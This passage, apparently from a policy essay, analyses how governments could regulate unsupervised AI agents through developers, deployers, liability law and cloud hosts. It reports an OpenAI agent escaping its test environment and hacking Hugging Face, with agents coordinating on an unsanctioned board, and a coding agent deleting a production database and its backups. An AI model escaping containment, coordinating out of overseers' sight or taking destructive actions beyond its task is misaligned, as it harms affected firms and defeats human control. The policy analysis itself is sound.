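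- **5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It needed government approval before giving any foreign national access to the models, inside or outside the United States.
- **By 10 p.m.** Both models were offline for every customer.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored general access the next day, nineteen days after the shut-off. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back a little earlier. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests.

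The government sent one letter, and in less than five hours a model that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" had been removed worldwide. The government didn't have to identify any deployers. No other way of stopping agents is nearly as fast.

But the shut-off stopped supervised and unsupervised agents alike. A company that could not establish its customers' nationality would be even less able to tell whether somebody was at a desk in the repair firm at 3 a.m. Unattended agents also did not have to stop for long, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and OpenClaw's owners can change models with one command. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right,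 the order removed one product while the worrying ability remained available in others.

The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed the export powers for AI systems that the public uses through an API. Anthropic complied but objected. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

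### The kill switch bill

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing it and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu presented the intrusion as proof that such safeguards should be mandatory, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the incident helps explain the attention the bill received but not its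 wording.

Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have duties only if it met all three of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or operates another system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
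- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that posed certain risks. After a serious incident, the department could order the company to take any of these steps. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

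These conditions leave out nearly all scaffold authors. OpenClaw's volunteers give their program away and do not host a model for anyone. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A large company that sold hosted agents built on someone else's model could be covered, because it would operate a system that includes that model. The repair firm would not be covered, because it does not offer its agent to anyone.

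The bill would cover scaffolds built by others only through the words "use pattern". A particular scaffold's traffic could count as a use pattern, and the bill would require the model's developer to be able to cut it off if it posed a risk of breaking the law. If Congress separately prohibited unattended agents, this clause would require developers to be able to cut off their traffic. Someone would still have to recognise that traffic, and a deployer could disguise it.

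The bill doesn't prohibit full autonomy. An emergency order requires a "covered incident", such as a system that resists a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. If an agent sends ten thousand fraudulent messages on its operator's instructions, the fraud alone would not qualify, because the operator intended it. Even the Hugging Face intrusion might not count, because the definition excludes structured testing, though the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent left the test environment.

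### Could scaffold authors be liable?

If model developers cannot see the approval step, a legislator might turn to the people who write it. They decide whether a scaffold requires permission and what it does by default.

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on parties other than the companies that build models. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they fall into certain categories, mainly prohibited practices, high-risk uses and systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. Article 25 exempts developers of open-source tools and components from having to sign agreements with the makers of high-risk systems that use them.

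Under the same article, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market. The high-risk list includes choosing between job applicants but not paying invoices. If the repair firm set its agent to screen applicants, the firm could become the provider, while the volunteer who wrote the scaffold would probably have no duties.

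The European Commission's guidelines apply a separate test to people who modify a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, they become its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A scaffold leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its author doesn't come near that threshold.

Liability law takes a similar approach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds the free scaffold into a product it sells can be liable for the scaffold's defects.

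In the United States, a ban on publishing scaffolds would also run into the constitutional protection of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one of the leading cases on computer code, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case arose from the restrictions on exporting encryption software in the 1990s. Those restrictions generally failed, according to Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

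The protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could defend a ban on scaffolds in the same way. Defending a ban on Huntley's loop would be harder, because the loop is a single line of ordinary commands.

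*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Williams and colleagues, considers a related group, the companies and individuals who adapt a model after its developer has released it. They can add capabilities or remove safety features, which may undermine rules on the original developer. They are numerous and varied, so regulating them directly would be hard to enforce and could stifle useful work. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for this group and binding rules that require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. If those measures prove insufficient, they leave open regulating the group directly.

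This approach works better for retraining than for scaffolds. A customer who wants to retrain a closed model normally has to use the developer's own service, where the developer can set limits, but the customer can build a scaffold without the developer's permission. Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries handle modifications, including aviation, where regulators certify changes to aircraft. But aircraft are large and registered, while OpenClaw's owners can remove the approval step by editing a settings file, and the change isn't visible from outside.

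A legislature might achieve more with a narrower rule that requires anyone who distributes a scaffold commercially to ship it with approvals switched on. This would affect the many owners who never change a default, without restricting the publication of code. It wouldn't stop anyone who wanted an unattended agent.

### Control of the model and control of the loop

The case for targeting developers is strong when the model itself is dangerous. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, concedes that developers often know most about what their models can do and can respond before a dangerous ability spreads. There are also few developers, and the events of June showed how quickly a government can make one act. A regulator worried about agents that break into computers would want the power to make developers act whether or not the agents' owners supervised them.

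Wang objects that a developer doesn't know the setting in which an agent acts and doesn't bear the full consequences. The developer can't tell whether the repair firm owes a supplier £840 or who at the firm may authorise the payment. Wang, who works at a company and is promoting a system for recording and approving agents' actions, would let developers restrict what models can do but give the organisation that deploys the agent the final decision on each important action. Wang also cites Goemans and colleagues, who argue that controls on models are no longer enough because scaffolds and other additions now provide some of a system's capabilities.

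The objection is decisive against a ban on full autonomy because deployers add the autonomy after the developer has released the model. Two agents can send identical requests to the same model and differ only in whether a person pressed a button. The developer could cut off both, cut off neither, or guess from timing and wording which one runs unattended, and it would sometimes guess wrong.

Developers could see more of how their models are used if they hosted the scaffold as well as the model. Anthropic already sells agents that run on its own infrastructure, and a law could require developers to offer closed models only in this form, with an approval step they control. This is the most effective rule that could be applied to developers, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. It would end the open API on which thousands of businesses have built software, and would give a handful of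 companies control over how everyone else uses AI. Customers would have a strong reason to move to open-weight models, which no developer can switch off, and those who stayed could still automate the approval click.

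## Can the people and firms that run agents be made to supervise them?

Whoever runs an agent decides whether anyone watches it, and so can most easily comply with a legal duty to supervise it. The European Union's AI Act imposes such a duty, but the duty covers only certain uses of AI, and lawmakers have postponed its start to December 2027 at the earliest.

### Europe regulates uses, not autonomy

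The Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

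The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but greater autonomy does not make a system high-risk under the Act. Starting from a system's use is sensible, because a closely watched agent that rejects benefit claims could do far more harm than an unattended one that sorts holiday photographs. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents built on language models were common, and lawmakers modelled it on product safety law, which starts from what a product is for.

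But the list of high-risk uses omits most ordinary commerce, such as running a shop, where the danger often comes from leaving an agent unsupervised. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Two articles deal with supervision of the listed uses. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar.

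Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

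Neither article generally requires a person to approve an action before the system takes it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are sometimes exempt. For other high-risk systems, the overseer could resemble the "observer" in Feng and colleagues' scale, who reads the logs and can press an off-switch. An agent that acts without approval may therefore be lawful even in a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues judge the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

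The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. In June the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Even then, a transitional rule exempts most systems already in use unless their design changes significantly.

### An invoice agent and a hiring agent

Suppose the repair firm were in Dublin, although the Act can also apply to firms outside the EU. Annex III does not list paying invoices, so Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to the firm's invoice agent, even in 2027. The bookkeeper can lawfully go home and leave the agent running.

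The firm then advertises for a technician and uses the same agent to sort the applications, which is a listed use. Narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless the system profiles people, and an agent can hardly rank applicants without profiling them. From December 2027 the firm would have to give somebody the training and authority to oversee the agent. If this six-person oven repair firm also counted as the provider, it would have to meet the design duties in Article 14 as well, which would be difficult for a business that small.

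The agent rejects 190 of 200 applications overnight. In the morning the owner reads the log and reinstates three. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the Act. A strict regulator could argue that Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use, and that nobody was overseeing it overnight. The firm could answer that the owner was able to reverse every rejection, but that answer would be much weaker if the agent had already emailed the applicants. With a turnover of €900,000, the firm could be fined at most €27,000.

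An older law comes closer to banning full autonomy in hiring. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can rely on exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, but must then usually let the applicant ask for a person to intervene. European data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement, so it would not be enough for an owner to approve the list of rejections without reading it. However, the rule covers only decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to most of what agents do, such as paying invoices.

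Private use falls outside the AI Act's duties too, because the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone whose OpenClaw agent answers family email has no duties under Article 26. If that person used the same agent to screen job applicants for a client, Article 26 could apply. National authorities are largely responsible for enforcement, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the expertise and money needed to supervise agents.

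### China's notices about OpenClaw

The closest thing to a real ban so far came from China in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The stated reason was security. Several organisations also had to report existing installations to their superiors so that officials could check and possibly remove them.

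The notices varied in strictness, and some reportedly required only prior approval. Meanwhile, local governments were reportedly subsidising adoption of the same software. The restriction applied only to certain workplaces, and companies and consumers elsewhere kept experimenting.

Unlike a regulator of the general public, a state employer owns the computers, can search them for a program, and can discipline an employee who hides one. Any large private firm could impose the same rule on its staff. The notices also named a product. That makes them easier to enforce than a rule about supervision, but which product someone uses is only loosely related to whether they supervise it. A clerk who approved every command OpenClaw ran would have broken the rule, while a colleague who left a different scaffold running all night might not have.

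It is hard to know how well the notices worked. Bloomberg Law relied on unnamed sources, and because the notices were internal, outsiders cannot easily find out how many installations officials discovered. The order to report existing installations suggests that the authorities did not know how many there were.

### Which decisions belong to the user

Two months later the Chinese government took a broader view of agents. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. The document promotes agents in science, industry and public services, and it also addresses who may take which decisions. Item 6 sorts them into three classes:

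- decisions that only the user may take
- decisions an agent may take if the user authorises it
- decisions an agent may take autonomously.

Users must keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and the final say over it, and agents must not exceed what the user has authorised. These rules are a more practical starting point than a ban on full autonomy because they allow an agent to work alone on some things and not others. The repair firm's agent might file messages by itself, pay known suppliers under a standing authorisation, and leave new suppliers to the bookkeeper. But item 6 does not assign payments or any other specific act to a class.

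Item 11 also varies oversight by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where people may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, which would probably include the invoice agent, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

The Opinions do not by themselves bind deployers. Most of the text assigns tasks to agencies and industry. One task, in item 6, is to "clearly define the boundaries" between the classes, and deployers cannot breach those boundaries until someone defines them. Also, under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create administrative penalties, and a ministry's "opinions" are none of these. The Opinions are still a guide to what Chinese regulators will do next. They support mandatory standards in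 healthcare, transport, media and public security, which could bind companies once they exist.

Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The March notices fit that description because officials restricted one program in offices where a leak would do the most damage, and did not treat unattended agents as unacceptable in general.

### A person does the accessing

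Even if no law requires deployers to supervise their agents, a government can still punish them for what the agents do. In the United States the obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, in certain circumstances, and lets some victims sue.

The first important appeal ruling on how the law applies to agents came in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, over shopping. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. If a user tells the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow this. Perplexity did not label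 the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026). The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person or an organisation and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so they asked whether Perplexity had used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point.

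The rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour also supported the result. In addition, if Perplexity was breaking in, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges did not believe Congress had intended to expose shoppers to that liability.

The ruling helps anyone who wants the law to concentrate on deployers, because it attributes the agent's access to the person who set the agent to work. But that person had chosen the task and was using her own Amazon account. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity, whose servers direct it, should answer for what it does. This argument becomes stronger as the user's instructions become vaguer, because someone who tells an agent to "sort out my finances" and leaves it unattended has done much less to choose which computers it enters. Smith limited the holding to the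 facts in the record, and left open both tort claims and cases in which the company has more control over the agent.

The problem is harder when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter, because the statute requires intent and a deployer who never imagined the break-in did not intend it. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no settled answer, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reached a similar view two months later.

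The leading example is the intrusion into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. According to the law firm DWT (2026), METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 carried out the attack. OpenAI had acknowledged responsibility, but prosecutors had brought no criminal charges by mid-October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). A plausible explanation is that intent is hard to prove, though prosecutors can have other reasons not to bring charges.

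The same statute works better when a person deliberately uses an agent to attack a system. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, a witness from the security company Dragos described an AI model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, where it attempted more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials. The attacker meant to get in, so prosecutors would not need a new theory of intent, though they would still have to find the attacker.

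### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap for attacks that nobody intended. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives a detailed account of its terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

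- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.
- The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt.

The operator clause matters most to deployers, and its effect depends largely on the word "recklessly". In criminal law, a reckless person consciously ignores a serious risk. The existing statute already punishes someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. As reported, the bill would let prosecutors prove that the operator knowingly ran the agent, rather than that the operator meant to enter the computer. They would still have to prove that someone was reckless.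 If that someone is the deployer, prosecutors have to show that it knew of the danger, and if it is the agent, courts will have to decide how software can consciously ignore a risk.

Suppose the repair firm's agent cannot find an invoice, guesses the password to a supplier's website and damages some files. If the firm had no warning that the agent might do this, it would probably not be liable under the reading based on the firm's own state of mind. If the agent had done the same thing a month earlier and the firm kept it running, the case against the firm would be strong. A record of human approvals might help the firm, but the bill as reported does not require one. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply if an agent paid the wrong supplier all night.

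The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's call for new regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so the senators will have to reintroduce theirs if it has not passed by early January 2027.

### Negligence and unforeseen acts

A victim who cannot prove intent can sue for negligence, which requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. An employer normally pays for an employee's careless mistakes at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software is not an employee, so the victim of an agent usually has to show that the deployer was careless, for example by giving the agent the bank password and no spending limit.

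The deployer will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake. Courts do not always accept this defence. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers went on a break and left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned him. Britain's highest court found in his favour. Burns were a foreseeable kind of injury from an unguarded lamp, so it did not matter that nobody could have predicted the explosion that caused them.

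Under this principle, the repair firm need not have foreseen that its agent would misread a particular message and email one customer's bank details to another. It is enough that the firm could have foreseen that an agent with access to the inbox might send private information to the wrong person. A break-in at a stranger's company is a different kind of harm. In 2024 a court might have found it unforeseeable, but that defence becomes weaker as newspapers report more incidents.

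Foreseeing a harm does not settle how much care the deployer owed. American courts often start from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which happens to concern a barge with nobody on board. The barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held its owner partly responsible, and reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent when

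B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose a night clerk to watch the invoice agent would cost the repair firm £150, and there is a 1% chance each night of a mistake that costs somebody else £5,000. The expected loss is £50, so the firm would not be negligent for failing to hire the clerk. But a filter that stops the agent sending bank details to unknown addresses might cost £1 a night. If it prevented even a tenth of the expected loss, or £5, leaving it out would be negligent. Negligence law therefore encourages cheap limits on what an agent can do, and seldom requires a person to sit and watch it.

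Watching an agent can also be useless when it acts quickly. In April 2026 a coding agent working on a routine task deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary. An observer with an off-switch would have had little chance of stopping the deletion. Requiring approval for deletions, or keeping a backup the agent could not reach, would have helped far more.

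Some legislatures have made such claims easier to bring. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant in a civil case from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which Mills describes as removing the "AI did it" defence. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, the kind office agents mostly cause. A customer of a company like PocketOS would often do better to sue for breach of contract.

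### A bank and a hobbyist

A ban on full autonomy would punish the deployer for running the agent unsupervised, whether or not anybody suffered. A deployer that weighs its costs will obey such a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, F the penalty and G what it gains by disobeying. Imagine a law that requires human approval for every important action an agent takes, with the AI Act's upper limit on fines for companies and a €2,000 fine for individuals. A bank with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. The gains and the chances of being caught in the table are invented, but they are of a plausible size.

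| | Bank, maximum fine | Bank, smaller fine | Anonymous hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from doing without approvals | €5 million | €5 million | €200 |
| Penalty | €600 million | €30 million | €2,000 |
| Chance of being caught in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected penalty | €60 million | €3 million | €0.20 |
| Chance of being caught needed to deter | above 0.8% | above 16.7% | above 10% |

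The maximum fine easily deters the bank. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though, and a fine of €30 million would deter the bank only if its chance of being caught rose above one in six. A regulator could achieve that, because supervisors already inspect banks, and banks keep staff rotas and logs and employ hundreds of people who might report a breach. A bank that breaks the rule could also lose its licence.

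None of this applies to a hobbyist who runs an open-source scaffold on a rented server under a false name. If his chance of being caught is 1 in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed €2 million to deter him, and he could not pay that. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. This matters most in cases like his, but making punishment more certain would require a way to trace an agent to its owner.

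A further €2,000 for failing to supervise an agent would not deter professional criminals either, because those who use agents for fraud already risk prison. The rule would have most effect on banks and other established firms, which already have reasons to be careful.

Nobody knows p, and the available incident counts are little help in estimating it. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reported in October that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including database deletions, intrusions and financial transactions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, though Cyera sells products to prevent such damage. According to *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), Axios put the number of security incidents at AI companies in the tens of thousands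 in September. Most of those were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

These totals differ so widely that they must measure different things, and they don't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous or people are reporting more. Researchers at MIT, who classify reports from the separate AI Incident Database, acknowledge that voluntary reporting biases their data. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents were running without supervision. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that even AI companies have no legal duty to report when hackers compromise their most advanced models, according to 葉.

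Better reporting would still miss most breaches of a ban, because people report incidents when something goes wrong. If a hobbyist's agent works unsupervised through the night and harms nobody, the hobbyist has broken the ban, but there is no victim to complain.

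## Can cloud and hosting companies act as gatekeepers?

Many deployers rent the computer their agent runs on, and a few large companies supply much of the world's rented computing. A cloud company that knew which customers ran unattended agents could close their accounts. But an agent usually depends on two computers of very different sizes, and a host that controls only the smaller one has little power over the agent.

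### A small computer and a large one

The small computer runs the scaffold, which takes very little computing power. An old laptop is enough, and so is a Raspberry Pi, a circuit board the size of a bank card that draws roughly five watts. A deployer who doesn't want a machine at home can rent part of a shared server for about $5 a month.

The large computer runs the model. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each they take up 1,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of thirteen Nvidia H100s, chips built for AI work that hold 80 gigabytes and can draw 700 watts apiece. The set could use 9,100 watts, about 1,800 times as much as the Raspberry Pi. (Smaller models need far less, and some run on a good home computer that no host controls.)

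The small computer is also very hard to notice. The heavy user in the earlier cost estimate used 144 million tokens in 30 days. At about four characters per token, that is 576 megabytes of text, or less than 12 minutes of high-definition video at three gigabytes an hour. The user's internet provider would see short encrypted connections to servers that also answer questions typed by millions of people. If a law made hosts remove scaffolds from rented servers, deployers could move the scaffolds to a spare laptop in an afternoon.

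That leaves the computer that runs the model as the only plausible chokepoint in hosting. What its owner knows about the repair firm depends on how the firm gets its inference:

- The firm can buy tokens from a cloud platform licensed to serve a closed model, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The platform handles every request and knows whose account it came from.
- It can buy tokens from a company that runs open-weight models on rented chips. The owner of the chips knows that company but has never heard of the repair firm.
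- It can rent the chips and load an open-weight model itself. The host then knows the firm but normally cannot see what it is running.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the American government require cloud companies to carry out know-your-customer checks on anyone using large amounts of computing to develop advanced AI. The companies would have to verify who these customers are and keep records of them, as banks have done for decades. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a general case for using compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, as intermediaries between governments and AI companies.

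Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers in regulating AI, much as airlines already check passengers' identities on behalf of governments. They argue that developers train and serve the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to detect, count and withhold than software or data. Few companies own that many chips, and each serves several AI companies, so a regulator has to deal with only a handful of firms.

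| Role | What the host does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues | Use against an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against expert attackers | None directly |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and what they use | High, since hosts already do this | Can help trace an agent to its owner |
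| Verifier | Checks identities, and the type and amount of computing | Likely for identities and large workloads, but not for details of code or data | Can show that a customer is running a model at scale, but not whether anyone supervises it |
| Enforcer | Cuts off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, but not for one model within it | Stops everything on the account, supervised or not |

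Some evidence suggests that hosts could verify what kind of AI workload a customer is running. Interviews with six commercial providers indicated that hosts often already record how much power their machines draw and how much data passes between them. In one experiment cited by Heim and colleagues, software used such measurements to distinguish between AI workloads from ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result would hold in a working data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

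The proposal is aimed at the few companies able to build or run the most advanced systems, not at the repair firm. It leaves out services that offer ready-made models, though a great many agents get their models through such services. Heim and colleagues suggest that future rules on deployed systems could take account of "the ability to act with limited direct supervision", but they leave the design of such rules to further research. None of the measurements they describe would show whether a system is supervised.

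### The proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to adopting one part of this scheme. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, and President Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

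The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require cloud providers to obtain a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have to verify all this before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers of American computing would have to do the same.

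Providers would also have to report any transaction in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of helping hackers. According to Akin, the department could also restrict service to foreigners it had reasonable grounds to think were using American servers for malicious hacking, and violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

The identity checks would apply to any service on which customers can run software of their choice, including small virtual servers and free trials. An American customer would be exempt once the provider had established that the customer and its owners were American. A British firm that rented a $5 server to run OpenClaw would have to identify itself. If it only bought tokens for a ready-made model, it probably would not, because it would not be running its own software on the provider's machines. The rule would therefore cover the server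 running the agent software, which is the easiest part to replace, but would often miss the computers running the model, which matter more for controlling unattended agents.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted the department to delay required reporting of AI training until allies agreed to matching rules. Critics had already argued that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

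The department stopped taking comments in April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order, one of the proposal's two legal bases, in January 2025. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and there is no sign that the department has adopted or withdrawn it since.

American cloud policy has focused on China. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that in November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on selling AI chips to third-party data centres abroad. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, describes the department's aim as restricting China's remote access to advanced computing. These measures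 give hosts a reason to check where a customer comes from, but not whether anyone is supervising the customer's agent.

### Eleven million heavy users

Rules on computing power usually apply above a threshold. Biden's order set one at 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of that size would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours.

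An agent's inference is tiny by comparison. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. A month of the heavy user's checks therefore takes about

2 × 32 billion × 144 million ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Matching the training run would take nearly 11 million such users. At the speed Heim and colleagues assume for training, one chip would do the heavy user's monthly work in 12 hours and the light user's in 36 minutes. These estimates are rough because chips are often less efficient at generating text than at training a model. But no plausible correction would bring a single agent close to the threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch one would also catch ordinary chatbot users.

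The measurements that identify a training run are also much less useful for identifying agents. A company that serves a model normally processes many customers' requests together on the same chips, so the power a chip draws reflects all of them. Software might recognise the pattern as inference, but it could not distinguish the repair firm's agent from a student's essay request running on the same chip.

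*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that customer checks would be harder in practice for inference than for training. Checks for training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while checks for inference would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs. The main existing thresholds impose no duties on inference.

A host could still check a customer's identity when they open an account, however little computing they later use. This would make owners such as the anonymous hobbyist easier to trace, though it would not detect unattended agents. The check fails if someone runs an agent on stolen computing capacity, because the account records then identify the victim of the theft.

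### Twenty ways to govern inference

Ansari's paper, published in September 2026, is the most systematic assessment so far of what governments could do at the point where models run. It rates twenty mechanisms in three groups:

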